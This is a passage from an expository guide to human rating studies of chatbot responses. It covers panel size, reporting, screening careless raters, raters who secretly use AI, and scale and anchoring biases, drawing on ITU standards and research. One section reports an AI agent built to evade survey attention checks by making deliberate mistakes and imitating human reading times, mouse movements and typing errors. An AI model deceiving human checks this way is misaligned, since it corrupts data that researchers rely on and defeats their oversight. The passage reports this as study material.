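Very small groups of raters are much less reliable. Pinson, in *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*, simulated informal judgments by taking one, two or three people from one laboratory and treating any difference in their average scores as real. She compared the results with those of a formal panel of 24 people from other laboratories. A single person typically ranked 10% to 13% of pairs in the opposite order to the panel, and three people did so for 6% to 8%. In the worst cases, these rates were about three times as high. Two formal tests contradict each other in only about 0.15% of pairs, partly because close pairs can be counted as ties in a formal test.

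This evidence all concerns pictures and sound. People probably disagree more about the quality of advice than about the quality of a blurred picture. If so, chatbot tests need larger panels than these to detect the same differences.

### What published studies do and report

Language researchers mostly use far smaller panels. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers in full. All were from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and used people to judge longer generated texts. Among those that reported these figures, the median was three annotators and 170 samples. With the illustrative standard deviations used above, three raters who each scored 170 responses would give a system's mean a margin of 0.58.

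None of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose each rater scores two responses, and the gap between the two scores varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of half a point, the study needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.5², or 32 raters. Detecting an average gap of a quarter of a point would take about 125.

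Only 9% of the papers gave statistical metrics, and about half included the guidelines that annotators followed. Mei and colleagues checked for 20 pieces of information and expected most studies to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported 7, and only five papers reported more than 13. Of the papers that described their annotators, 13% used their own authors, but ITU's rule against raters involved in development would exclude them.

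The survey has limits. It covers yes-or-no judgments and paired comparisons as well as rating scales, and three specialists with a detailed rubric may need less averaging than three members of the public. A single coder read most of the papers and may have missed details in an appendix, although a lead researcher rechecked 105 of them. But the coders gave credit for even a vague mention of an item, so a paper could score well without giving enough detail to repeat its test.

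Mei and colleagues offer a single paragraph about their own study as a minimum template, which shows that good reporting needn't take much space. Combining their criteria with the list in BT.500, a minimal report on a chatbot test would contain:

- the exact question, scale and instructions, with a picture of the rating screen
- the number of prompts, where they came from and how the developer chose them
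- the number of raters, who they were, how the developer recruited, trained and paid them, and any connection they had with the system
- how many people rated each response, how many responses each person rated, and whether the same people rated every system
- the mean, the number of votes in each category, and a 95% interval, with a statement of whether it allows for prompts, raters or both
- a measure of agreement between raters
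- any raters or ratings removed, with the means before and after

The individual ratings should accompany the report, with a code in place of each rater's name. Without them, nobody else can separate the error due to raters from the error due to prompts. Pinson had the average scores from another 28 video tests, but she couldn't calculate a detectable difference for any of them because she didn't have the individual ratings.

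## Screening raters when there is no correct rating

Suppose nineteen of twenty raters give the advice about the father's driving a 4 or a 5, and the last gives it a 1. That rater may have clicked without reading, or may have noticed that the father lives miles from a bus stop and that the advice would leave him stranded. The rating looks the same either way, and there is no correct rating to check it against. Removing a careless rater makes the average more accurate, but removing an honest dissenter makes it a worse measure of what people think and may hide a real fault in the advice.

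Developers can screen people before the test, plant checks in it, or remove raters afterwards on statistical grounds. The risk of excluding raters who disagree with the majority is lowest before the test, when nobody has rated anything yet, and highest afterwards.

### Qualification and training

For television tests, ITU has experimenters check viewers' eyesight and colour vision. Its crowdsourcing standard for speech, P.808, includes questions about hearing, language proficiency, equipment and any previous work on speech quality. For chatbot responses, the closest equivalent is a reading test in the same language.

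A qualification test can also include judgments that hardly anyone would dispute. The crowd raters in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) first read a conversation that offered two possible replies at each of four points, one of them clearly better. They had two tries to pick the better reply at all four points. Someone guessing at random would pass about 12% of the time (1 − (15/16)² ≈ 0.12).

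Qualifying raters separately takes time because the developer has to wait for those who pass to return. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, put the qualification questions into each person's first rating task instead. In several trial runs, this cut the time to complete a test by a factor of four to five.

### Trap questions, gold items and time checks

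A trap question includes an instruction to choose a particular answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people judge posts about well-being, included three trap questions in each batch of 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two. With five options, a rater who clicked at random would still get at least two right about 10% of the time. Trap questions don't exclude anyone for an unusual opinion, but a correct answer shows only that the rater read that item.

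A gold item looks like any other item, but the developer has decided beforehand which ratings are acceptable. It can therefore catch raters who read everything but misunderstood the scale. If sensible people differ on the item, it can also catch raters who simply disagree with the developer, so gold items should be plainly good or plainly bad.

Naderi and Cutler's work on speech gives some idea of how much gold items help. Their toolkit runs P.808 tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. To validate it, they had crowd raters score 200 recordings, covering 50 kinds of transmission fault, that a laboratory panel had already rated. The crowd's mean scores correlated with the panel's at 0.954.

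Naderi and Cutler then ran another test on five separate days, with new raters each day. The ICC, which here measures how closely the mean scores from the five runs matched, was 0.705 for submissions that passed the gold item and 0.063 for those that failed it. They caution that the two groups differed in size, so the figures do not give the exact effect of the check. If far fewer submissions failed than passed, the failing group's averages would have varied more from run to run even if its raters had been equally careful.

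The trap questions caught only eight submissions across all five runs, probably because the training included an example of one. Naderi and Cutler still keep them, citing earlier studies in which people worked more carefully when they knew such questions were there.

Time checks are weaker evidence. A person who scores a 600-word response after ten seconds cannot have read it, so the developer can safely discard the rating. But careless raters are often slow. In a test of chatbots described below, the people who failed quality control took slightly longer per conversation than those who passed (7.0 minutes compared with 6.5 in the first run). They may have been multitasking.

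### Spoiled responses

Speech engineers can make a bad gold item by adding noise to a recording. For text, a developer can deliberately spoil a response, for example by replacing the second paragraph of the advice about the father's driving with one from an answer about a custody dispute. The rater sees the original and the spoiled copy at different points in the session, and passes by scoring the spoiled copy lower. A lenient rater who gives the original 5 and the copy 4 passes, as does a strict rater who gives them 2 and 1. The check doesn't require a correct rating, only agreement that the spoiled copy is worse.

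In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to whole conversations without any reference. Each crowd rater chatted with six chatbots in random order, choosing the topic and making at least ten contributions to each conversation. After each conversation, the rater scored seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting", from 0 to 100. Five of the chatbots were ordinary, and the sixth gave replies drawn at random from other dialogues, with some of the words swapped for words from elsewhere. Ji and colleagues tested whether each rater had scored the sixth chatbot significantly lower than the other five and dropped every rater for whom p was 0.05 or more.

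They chose a bad gold item over a good one because anyone who gives everything a high score would pass a check made up of good items. In their experience, many crowd workers try this.

In the first run, 173 of 249 people passed the check, and in an exact repeat, 139 of 248 did. Pairs of raters who had passed mostly agreed with each other, with correlations that peaked between 0.6 and 0.7, while pairs who had failed agreed little more than they would by chance. The ten chatbots' average scores correlated at 0.969 between the two runs.

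That is strong evidence that a screened crowd can rank chatbots repeatably without references, but weaker evidence that it can do so when the chatbots are close in quality. The chatbots ranged from poor to fairly good, and each one's average rested on more than 700 ratings. The two runs matched on 82% of the verdicts about whether one chatbot was significantly better than another. Ji and colleagues also adjusted the scores for each rater's strictness, so the repeatability is not due to screening alone.

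A spoiled item can be too easy, since even a skimming reader notices a reply that makes no sense. It can also be so hard that careful raters fail it. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), about a fifth of the items were checks, either spoiled translations or exact repeats. Only about 20% of the crowd workers met the standard for telling good translations from spoiled ones, and the other 80% were probably not all careless.

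With too few checks, a significance test can fail even a perfect rater. Suppose the developer counts how often a rater scores the spoiled copy lower and compares this with coin-flipping. Four correct pairs out of four give p = 0.0625, which misses the 0.05 threshold. Five out of five pass at p = 0.031, but one mistake in five raises p to 0.19. With eight pairs, a rater can make one mistake and still pass, at p = 0.035.

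The spoiled response also has to be worse on the quality that people are rating. A stray paragraph about custody makes the driving advice less helpful but no more dangerous. For a harmlessness test, the developer could instead insert a suggestion to withhold the father's heart medicine until he hands over the keys.

### Rejecting raters afterwards

BT.500, the ITU's television standard, includes a statistical rule that needs neither gold items nor traps. It compares each rater with the rest of the panel in four steps.

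1. For every item, the analyst calculates the mean, the standard deviation and the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. (It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average square.)
2. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, the analyst treats the ratings as roughly normal and sets limits two standard deviations above and below the mean. Otherwise the limits are √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations away.
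3. For each rater, the analyst counts P, the number of ratings at or above the upper limit, and Q, the number at or below the lower one.
4. The analyst removes the rater if (P + Q) / number of items is more than 5% and |P − Q| / (P + Q) is less than 30%.

The two conditions in the last step do different jobs. Here are two raters who each scored 100 items:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Far above the panel (P) | 5 | 9 |
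| Far below the panel (Q) | 4 | 0 |
| (P + Q) / 100 | 9% | 9% |
| \|P − Q\| / (P + Q) | 1/9 = 11% | 9/9 = 100% |
| Result | Removed | Kept |

Raters A and B are far from the panel equally often. Rater A rates both above and below the panel, as an erratic person would, while Rater B is only lenient. The rule removes A and keeps B, whose leniency the analyst can correct for later. *Subject Screening* (Pinson, 2015) warns that the BT.500 method might discard people who score consistently high or low, but the 30% condition prevents this.

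ITU restricts the rule to small panels of non-experts, for example fewer than 20 people, and allows it to be applied only once per experiment. Each removal narrows the spread of the remaining ratings, which can push more people outside the limits if the rule is applied again.

In panels that small, no rating can reach the wide limits, because a rating in a panel of N people can be at most (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the mean, which is 4.25 for 20 people. If nineteen people give a response a 5 and one gives it a 1, the kurtosis is about 18, so the wide limits apply and the rating doesn't count against the dissenter, even though the disagreement is as extreme as possible. Someone who gives everything a 3 will also usually pass the screening, because the middle of the scale is seldom far from the mean. Naderi and Cutler's toolkit has a separate check for ratings that vary too little.

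P.910, the multimedia standard, screens raters by correlation. The analyst correlates each person's ratings with the panel's means, removes anyone below 0.75, recalculates the means and repeats until everyone left is above the threshold. A rater's strictness doesn't affect the result here either, because someone who scores every item a point lower than the panel's mean still correlates with it perfectly.

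Viola and Janowski (2025), in *A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments*, compared the two rules on artificial data, where they knew which raters were unreliable. They simulated 24 people rating 160 videos and randomly shuffled some people's scores. The correlation rule caught every fully shuffled rater, even when they were the majority, and hardly ever removed anyone else. The BT.500 rule missed some even when few raters were shuffled. In simulations with unusually precise raters, it caught none once 17 of the 24 were random, because its limits were so wide that random scores no longer stood out.

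Both rules still did more good than harm. With ten random raters among 24 typical ones, the mean scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.52 points relative to the true quality without screening, and at most 0.27 with the BT.500 rule.

The simulated people differed in strictness and precision, but they all had the same idea of quality. Viola and Janowski therefore show how well the rules find people who click at random, but not how many honest raters the rules would remove from a chatbot test for disagreeing with the others.

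The grading-scale study by Li and colleagues suggests that screening could remove many careful raters. For answers to open-ended requests, the estimated ICC of a single student's ratings was 0.43. A typical student's ratings would then correlate with the average of a very large panel at about √0.43, or 0.66. The correlation would be somewhat higher if part of the disagreement came from some students being stricter than others, but a cutoff of 0.75 could still easily remove careful people over ordinary differences of opinion.

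BT.500 also contains a correlation rule, with a threshold that adapts to the panel. For tests that show one item at a time, the threshold is 0.7 or the panel's average correlation minus one standard deviation, whichever is lower. If raters correlate with the panel's means at 0.65 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is 0.55. This suits chatbot responses better, but in a panel with a bell-shaped spread of correlations it would remove about 16% of raters even if they were all careful. Both standards also describe a gentler method that gives inconsistent raters less weight instead of removing them.

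### Raters who use AI

A crowd rater can now paste a prompt and response into a chatbot and click whatever score it suggests. This is especially damaging when the developer wants human ratings to test an automated judge, because the developer is then partly comparing the judge's grades with another AI's.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured a milder form of the problem in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, some of whom saw an AI's suggested labels for subjective tasks. These workers saved no time, but they followed the suggestions so often that the mix of labels moved towards the AI's. When the researchers used these labels to grade AI models, the models' F1 scores (a common measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

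*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how often people use AI on their own initiative. The researchers matched chat histories donated by weekly ChatGPT users on one high-quality research platform with the platform's records of 712,930 submissions. About 1% of the submissions involved AI, and that share did not detectably increase over more than three years. Most of the workers (68%) had used AI at least once, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A developer can therefore limit the damage by capping how many responses one person may rate.

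Half of the assisted submissions had bounded answers, such as a choice from a list, which the platform's AI detector does not cover. Ratings are also bounded answers. The platform's clients almost always paid for assisted work, even when they had prohibited AI, so a high approval rate is poor evidence that a rater works unaided. The histories covered only ChatGPT, so Guntuku may have missed people who used other AI tools.

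The share of participants suspected of using AI to write their answers can differ greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025 on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, accepting only people with approval rates above 98%. Based on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions, they suspected 8% of the Prolific group and 83.7% of the MTurk group of using AI. The groups had about 50 people each, and some of the MTurk admissions may have been careless clicks, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

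AI agents that complete a whole task on their own appear to be much rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, from April 2026, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of cases on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. The MTurk cases looked more like old-fashioned scripted bots than AI agents. Differences in the quality of human participants between platforms mattered several times more than agents did.

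Prolific has a conflict of interest in this study. It funded the work, employs two of the researchers and built the detection tool, which outsiders cannot inspect (Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports higher figures: between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the online failures may have been distracted humans, so these are not direct counts of agents, but even the lowest figure is well above 1%.

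Ordinary attention checks offer almost no protection against a capable AI agent. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that passed 99.8% of common quality checks, according to Mint's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish*. It deliberately made mistakes on questions that would be suspiciously easy for a machine. Thubron, in *This AI mimics humans so perfectly it can corrupt public opinion polls*, reports that it also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

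Checks designed to catch AI agents work much better than traditional attention checks. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* describes visual puzzles that people find easy and current AI models find hard. The puzzles caught 97.1% of 526 agents, while traditional attention checks caught 2.3%, but they also wrongly flagged 4.1% of the human participants. When agents are rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones. If 10 of 1,000 raters are agents, the puzzles will catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 41 people, so four out of five of those removed will be human. The puzzles also don't detect a person who solves them and then asks a chatbot for the ratings.

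To catch raters who use AI to answer, a developer can record when someone copies the text of an item. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* did this, and also prohibited AI and blocked known agents. Copying is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because some honest raters copy text to look up a word. A rater can also avoid the check by taking a screenshot.

Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it, and none appeared to. Four of the 50 they didn't ask appeared to use it, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk was less successful. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

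*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring raters by how much their labels help predict other people's labels, beyond what an AI's labels already predict. Someone who copies the AI adds no information and scores low. An honest rater whose opinions nobody else shares might also score low.

Trained raters also use AI. In interviews with *New Scientist*, summarized in HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, people paid to help train AI models admitted letting chatbots do the work. One, who had been promoted to catching offenders, described software that captured workers' screens at random times. The interviews don't show how common chatbot use is among raters, but they suggest that a contract and written guidelines may not prevent it.

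### What removal costs and how to report it

Suppose 30 people rate a joke in a chatbot's response for harmlessness. Twenty-four of them give it an average of 4.5, and the other six, who belong to the group the joke is about, give it an average of 2. The overall mean is 4.0. If these six often differ from the majority, a correlation rule may remove them and raise the mean to 4.5. The remaining raters will agree better, and the developer may take this as proof that the screening worked. In one set of harm ratings, covered in the section on agreement, removing inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of the verdicts.

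Pinson describes two positions on removing raters. Many experimenters would rather lose some valid raters than keep any invalid ones. Many psychologists would keep everybody except those who clearly misunderstood the task or found it too hard, such as a person who used the scale upside down or gave every item the same rating. On this view, if nobody can explain why a person scored differently, the difference is genuine and belongs in the results.

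For chatbot responses, the psychologists' position is the better default because differences of opinion are part of what the test measures. Failing a trap question or rating a deliberately spoiled response above the original is evidence of carelessness, whatever the majority thinks. Low correlation with the panel is a good reason to review a rater's ratings or ask about them, but not to delete them automatically.

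The developer should set the screening rule before seeing which chatbot wins. Otherwise they may be tempted to try several thresholds and keep the one that gives the result they prefer. ITU requires reporting the means from before and after any removal. Pinson recommends giving the exact reason for each removal and analysing the data with and without the removed raters, especially when they are a large part of the panel, as in Ji and colleagues' repeat run, which lost 44% of its raters.

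Practice is less consistent when researchers suspect AI use. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers and 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Of those 44, 57% excluded such answers, 27% kept them with a label and 14% kept them without special treatment (some did more than one). Labelling is the most useful of these for ratings, because readers can then recalculate the mean under a stricter or looser rule than the developer's.

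## How other items in the test move a score, and how anchors steady it

Even a careful rater scores a response partly by comparison with the others in the session. The same advice about an elderly father's driving might get a 4 among muddled or evasive responses and a 3 among excellent ones. One cause is range-equalizing bias, the tendency to use the whole scale regardless of how much the responses differ in quality. Order also matters, because a mediocre response looks worse right after several good ones. Developers can reduce both effects by randomizing the order and adding anchors, which are items or descriptions of fixed quality.

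### How far a score can fall in better company

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured range-equalizing bias by removing the weaker systems from a test. They started from an existing dataset in which 304 listeners had scored samples from 187 speech systems, including more than a decade of synthetic voices and some recordings of real speakers. New listeners then rated only the top half of the systems by average score, and others rated roughly the top quarter, eighth or sixteenth. Listeners heard one sample at a time and rated it on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. Each new listener took part in only one test.

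| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 | Largest drop from the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | 304 | 304 | 2 | |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 1.28 |

In the original test, no sample from the top 11 systems received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The system that now came last scored 1.28 points lower than before, while the scores of the best systems barely changed (the largest rise was 0.15). The largest drop was about as big in the wide tests as in the narrow ones, so Cooper and Yamagishi expect that a system may lose up to about a point whenever it is tested alongside stronger systems.

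Sampling error explains little of this. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, an average of 304 ratings has a margin of error of roughly a tenth of a point. But the new listeners were different people, and Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the original score of the system that fell furthest was unreliable, because that system also came last among the 23.

The narrower range helped listeners tell good systems apart. Of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems, 2 differed significantly in the full test and 25 in each of the two narrowest tests. Extra ratings can't be the whole reason, since the listeners who heard 93 systems separated 11 of these pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as in the full test. The correction for multiple comparisons may have contributed. If it covered every pair in a test, it was far stricter for the 17,391 pairs in the full test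 than for 55. The ranking of the top 11 also changed, and their scores in the narrowest test had a correlation of only 0.42 with their scores in the full test. But the two pairs that differed significantly in the full test kept their order.

Even in the narrow tests, listeners chose the upper categories more often than the lower ones, although they had heard none of the poor systems. Cooper and Yamagishi take this as a sign that people keep some absolute sense of quality and don't judge purely by comparison. But five of the top 11 "systems" were human speech, which weakens the evidence. If nearly half the samples are clearly better than the rest, high scores will be common even if raters only compare samples with each other.

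Published scores for the same system can also fall from one study to the next. The developers of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesizer, reported a mean opinion score of 4.53 in 2018. A study from 2020 gave it 4.20, and another from 2022 gave it 3.01. Cooper and Yamagishi say these figures are not comparable because the studies used different listeners, sentences, training data, system configurations and steps on the rating scale. Better competitors may have lowered the score, but so may any of these other differences. Cooper and Yamagishi also describe a clearer case, a re-test of three systems from a 2013 competition. Rated alongside four modern systems, the three old ones lost a full point and kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

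These results fit ITU's warning against interpreting most television scores "in absolute terms". Zielinski, Rumsey and Bech (2008), in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests*, reach the same conclusion about sound. They estimate that influences such as preferences, expectations, mood and the look of the equipment can cause errors of up to 40% of the scale. Zielinski (2016), in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, advises researchers not to draw conclusions from the word printed beside a score. On that view, an average of 4.0 shows only that raters placed a chatbot high among the responses they saw, not that the chatbot is good. A published score therefore needs a description of what else was in the test. A separate ITU standard, P.800.2 (2016), covers the minimum information that should accompany a mean opinion score.

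Range-equalizing bias could do the most damage when a developer compares scores with a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer won't release a chatbot if any response averages above 3 for harmfulness. As chatbots get safer, the worst response in the test may be a tasteless joke, and raters who stretch the scale could give it the 5 that bomb-making instructions used to get. The opposite error is more dangerous because a harmful response could pass. In a test full of bomb-making instructions, bad advice about heart medicine could get a 2.

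### Order effects

According to the ITU, viewers may rate a badly degraded picture lower than they otherwise would if it follows a string of slightly degraded ones. Laboratories in four countries investigated such effects by putting the same test pictures into two series, one with mostly weak degradation and one with mostly strong. A picture's rating could fall when the other pictures were weakly degraded and rise when they were strongly degraded.

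The effect was strongest when viewers saw the original and the degraded version, each twice, and then judged how annoying the damage was. It did not appear when viewers scored the original as well as the degraded version and the analyst took the difference. Showing the original therefore didn't prevent the effect, but subtracting its score may have, because a shift common to both scores cancels out. None of the methods was absolute category rating, so the results don't show how large the effect is when raters see each item alone.

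If each rater sees the responses in a separate random order, the effects of sequence roughly cancel over many raters, because the driving advice will follow a brilliant response for one rater and a dreadful one for another. The individual ratings will spread out more, though. Randomizing doesn't remove the effect of range, because every rater still sees much the same mix of responses, so the developer has to control the mix itself.

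### Direct and indirect anchors

The ITU's basic advice is to cover the full range of quality in every session. If the systems under test don't cover it, the experimenter can add items from the extremes. In direct anchoring, the experimenter shows these items as examples and tells raters that they are the extremes. In indirect anchoring, the experimenter scatters them through the session without labeling them.

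Direct anchors for a chatbot could be two example responses, shown on a practice screen, to a question about how to persuade a mother to wear a hearing aid. The example of a 1 might contain only the information that shops sell hearing aids. The example of a 5 might include a way to raise the subject, instructions for arranging a hearing test and advice on what to do if she refuses.

Naming an anchor can distort how people rate it. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (Dick, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), two groups of eight students learned to rate audio from 0 to 100. Both groups trained with the same material, including two muffled recordings that served as anchors, but the instructor used the word "anchor" with only one group. In the test, that group scored the muffled recordings more than 10 points lower when they served as anchors for other kinds of damage than when they appeared among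 other muffled recordings. The students put the anchors at the bottom of the scale and everything else above them. This was a mistake for one of the two anchors, which was meant to mark middling quality.

The other group and 26 more experienced listeners mostly rated the muffled recordings consistently. Dick and colleagues suggest not drawing listeners' attention to anchors. Groups of eight are small, but the result is a reason to name only anchors that belong at the ends of the scale.

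Indirect anchors avoid this problem but have a drawback. Including a terrible response in every session steadies the bottom of the scale but also widens the range of quality, and in Cooper and Yamagishi's tests with a wide range, listeners could hardly tell the best systems apart. How bad the anchor should be therefore depends on the purpose of the test.

Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, tested different anchors in speech. MUSHRA (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor) is a standard listening test where people compare several versions of a recording side by side and score each from 0 to 100. These versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and at least one anchor. Listeners can also play the labelled original at any time. In Lechler and Balić's version, listeners score one system at a time, always with the same reference and anchor. The analyst then rescales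 the scores so that the reference and anchor have fixed values.

In one experiment with a fairly good anchor, the rescaled scores of four speech codecs (programs that compress speech) came within 0.53 points of their scores in a full MUSHRA test. Listeners also told apart two similar codecs that raters using absolute category rating could not. Some of the agreement with MUSHRA comes from the rescaling itself, which forces both ends of the scale to match. The absolute ratings were not adjusted this way.

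The choice of anchor can change which system scores higher. In the single-system test, one high-quality codec scored below another with a poor anchor but above it with a better one. Lechler and Balić repeated the first result but could not fully explain it. They recommend choosing a reference and anchor that closely bound the expected range of quality. A developer comparing two good chatbots would then add a mediocre response rather than gibberish. A developer tracking chatbots over several years needs a wider range, so that later versions still fall within it.

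Scores can shift with the other items in a test even when the anchors are fixed. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a MUSHRA experiment in which the anchors stayed the same but scores changed with the proportion of good and bad samples, with discrepancies of up to 22%. Anchors set the ends of the range, but people also tend to spread their ratings evenly, so a test with many good responses can still lower the scores of some of them.

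### Hidden references and visible ones

The analyst can also subtract the rating of an item that appears in every session from the ratings of the other items. In video tests, this shared item is the hidden original. If the surrounding items make a rater mark everything half a point lower, the ratings of the original and the test video both fall, and the difference between them stays the same. In Naderi and Cutler's repeated speech tests, difference scores removed an offset between runs.

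A chatbot's response has no original to compare it with, but the subtraction works with any fixed response. A developer could put the same mediocre response into every session and report how far the others score above or below it. This corrects the scores when the other items raise or lower all ratings by the same amount, but not when they change the distances between ratings. If a narrow range of quality leads raters to double those distances, the differences double too. Subtraction also adds noise. If each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two ratings has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.0. It is better to subtract the average rating of several fixed responses, which adds less noise.

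Showing raters a model answer openly can penalize responses that are good in a different way. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) collected 246,000 ratings of Hindi and Tamil speech from 492 listeners, who scored three speech synthesizers and a human speaker. They ran the standard test, which includes a labelled human recording, and a variant in which that recording appeared only among the unlabelled versions. The table gives the scores of the best synthesizer in each language and of the unlabelled human recording.

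| Test | Tamil: synthesizer | Tamil: human | Hindi: synthesizer | Hindi: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a labelled reference | 71.38 | 85.22 | 67.65 | 84.18 |
| Without one | 76.64 | 78.69 | 68.75 | 76.39 |

Removing the label cut the gap between the synthesizer and the human recording in Tamil from about 14 points to 2. In a separate blind test, 15 listeners slightly preferred the synthesizer to the human recording (by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to +3). The large gap in the standard test was therefore mostly a penalty for sounding different from the reference. In Hindi, removing the label only halved the gap, although listeners in the blind test rated the best synthesizer and the human recording almost equally. Raters who see a model answer to a chatbot prompt could likewise penalize good responses for differing from it.

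A visible reference can also distort rater screening. The MUSHRA standard excludes anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of items. When a synthetic voice is as good as the human one, this rule can remove people who honestly preferred the synthetic voice. Varadhan and colleagues found that stricter versions of the rule did not change the ranking but raised the human recording's score and lowered the synthesizers' scores.

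The Hindi anchor scored too high. It was a human recording with reduced sound quality, and it scored 70.81, above all three synthesizers, probably because it kept the speaker's natural rhythm. The Tamil anchor, which had flattened pitch, mispronunciations and skipped words, scored 20.08. A low anchor has to do badly on the quality people are rating, so excellent advice full of spelling mistakes would be a poor low anchor for helpfulness.

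### Descriptions as anchors

A written description can define a point on the scale without giving raters a text to match. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that used such descriptions with AI conversations, although most of its questions were about sound and delivery. Three annotators scored 209 recordings from a customer-support voice agent, including 57 clips with deliberate defects, on eight qualities from 1 to 5. They could see descriptions of points 1, 3 and 5 throughout, and they held a calibration meeting before the main batch.

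The three annotators' averages still differed by more than a point on some qualities. For speech clarity, one annotator averaged 3.74 and another 4.85, and for audio clarity the averages were 3.66 and 4.78. Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.15 and 0.08 on all eight qualities. Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to scores clustering near the top of the scale, which can produce an alpha near zero even when raters mostly agree. That clustering doesn't explain the gaps between the averages, since all three annotators scored the same recordings. But no comparison group worked without the descriptions, so the gaps might have been wider without them.

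More detailed instructions had a clearer effect in Varadhan and colleagues' work. They gave 20 listeners in each language a score sheet for counting specific faults, such as mispronounced words, unnatural pauses and skipped words. Listeners also scored liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100, and a formula combined everything into one score. The standard deviation of the scores was 43% lower than in the standard test for Hindi and 53% lower for Tamil.

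A formula can shrink the spread of ratings by squeezing all scores together, but that would also shrink the differences between systems. In Tamil, the spread more than halved with the score sheet, while the gap between the best synthesizer and FastSpeech2 barely changed, from 6.4 points in the standard test to 6.5. In Hindi, the spread fell by almost half, and the gap between the best and worst synthesizers narrowed from 3.5 points to 2.9.

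The score sheet therefore made the same differences easier to detect, but the researchers chose the weights in the formula. Listeners could revise their entries if the total seemed wrong, and did so in only 1.3% of cases. They might have agreed with the formula, or they might not have bothered to make changes. A chatbot developer could similarly have raters count factual errors, missing steps and irrelevant paragraphs. Raters would probably agree more about the counts than about overall helpfulness, but the developer would decide how many irrelevant paragraphs are as bad as one factual error.

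### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers face a related problem, because people from different countries can mean different things by the same answer. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five answers ran from no say at all to unlimited say. On average, the Mexicans reported less say than the Chinese, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election and Chinese citizens had no comparable power.

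The respondents also answered the same question about five imaginary people without clean drinking water, each described in a short vignette. At one extreme, Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who is about to win. At the other, Moses can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares and suffers in silence. Since everyone rates the same vignettes, differences in their ratings show differences in how they use the scale.

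King and colleagues then replaced each person's answer with its position among that person's vignette ratings. This reversed the country comparison, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of Moses.

The recoding works for chatbot responses too. Suppose each rater scores a weak anchor response and a strong one as well as the driving advice. The new code for the advice is:

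- 1 if the rater scored it below the weak anchor
- 2 if equal to the weak anchor
- 3 if between the two
- 4 if equal to the strong anchor
- 5 if above the strong anchor

A strict rater might give the weak anchor 1, the advice 2 and the strong anchor 3, while a lenient rater might give them 3, 4 and 5. Both raters get a code of 3 for the advice, although their ratings were two points apart. If a rater gives both anchors the same score or puts them in the wrong order, the code becomes ambiguous, and with only five categories this could happen often. King and colleagues offer a statistical model that handles such errors better and requires vignette ratings from only some respondents. Other models estimate strictness from the ordinary ratings without any anchors.

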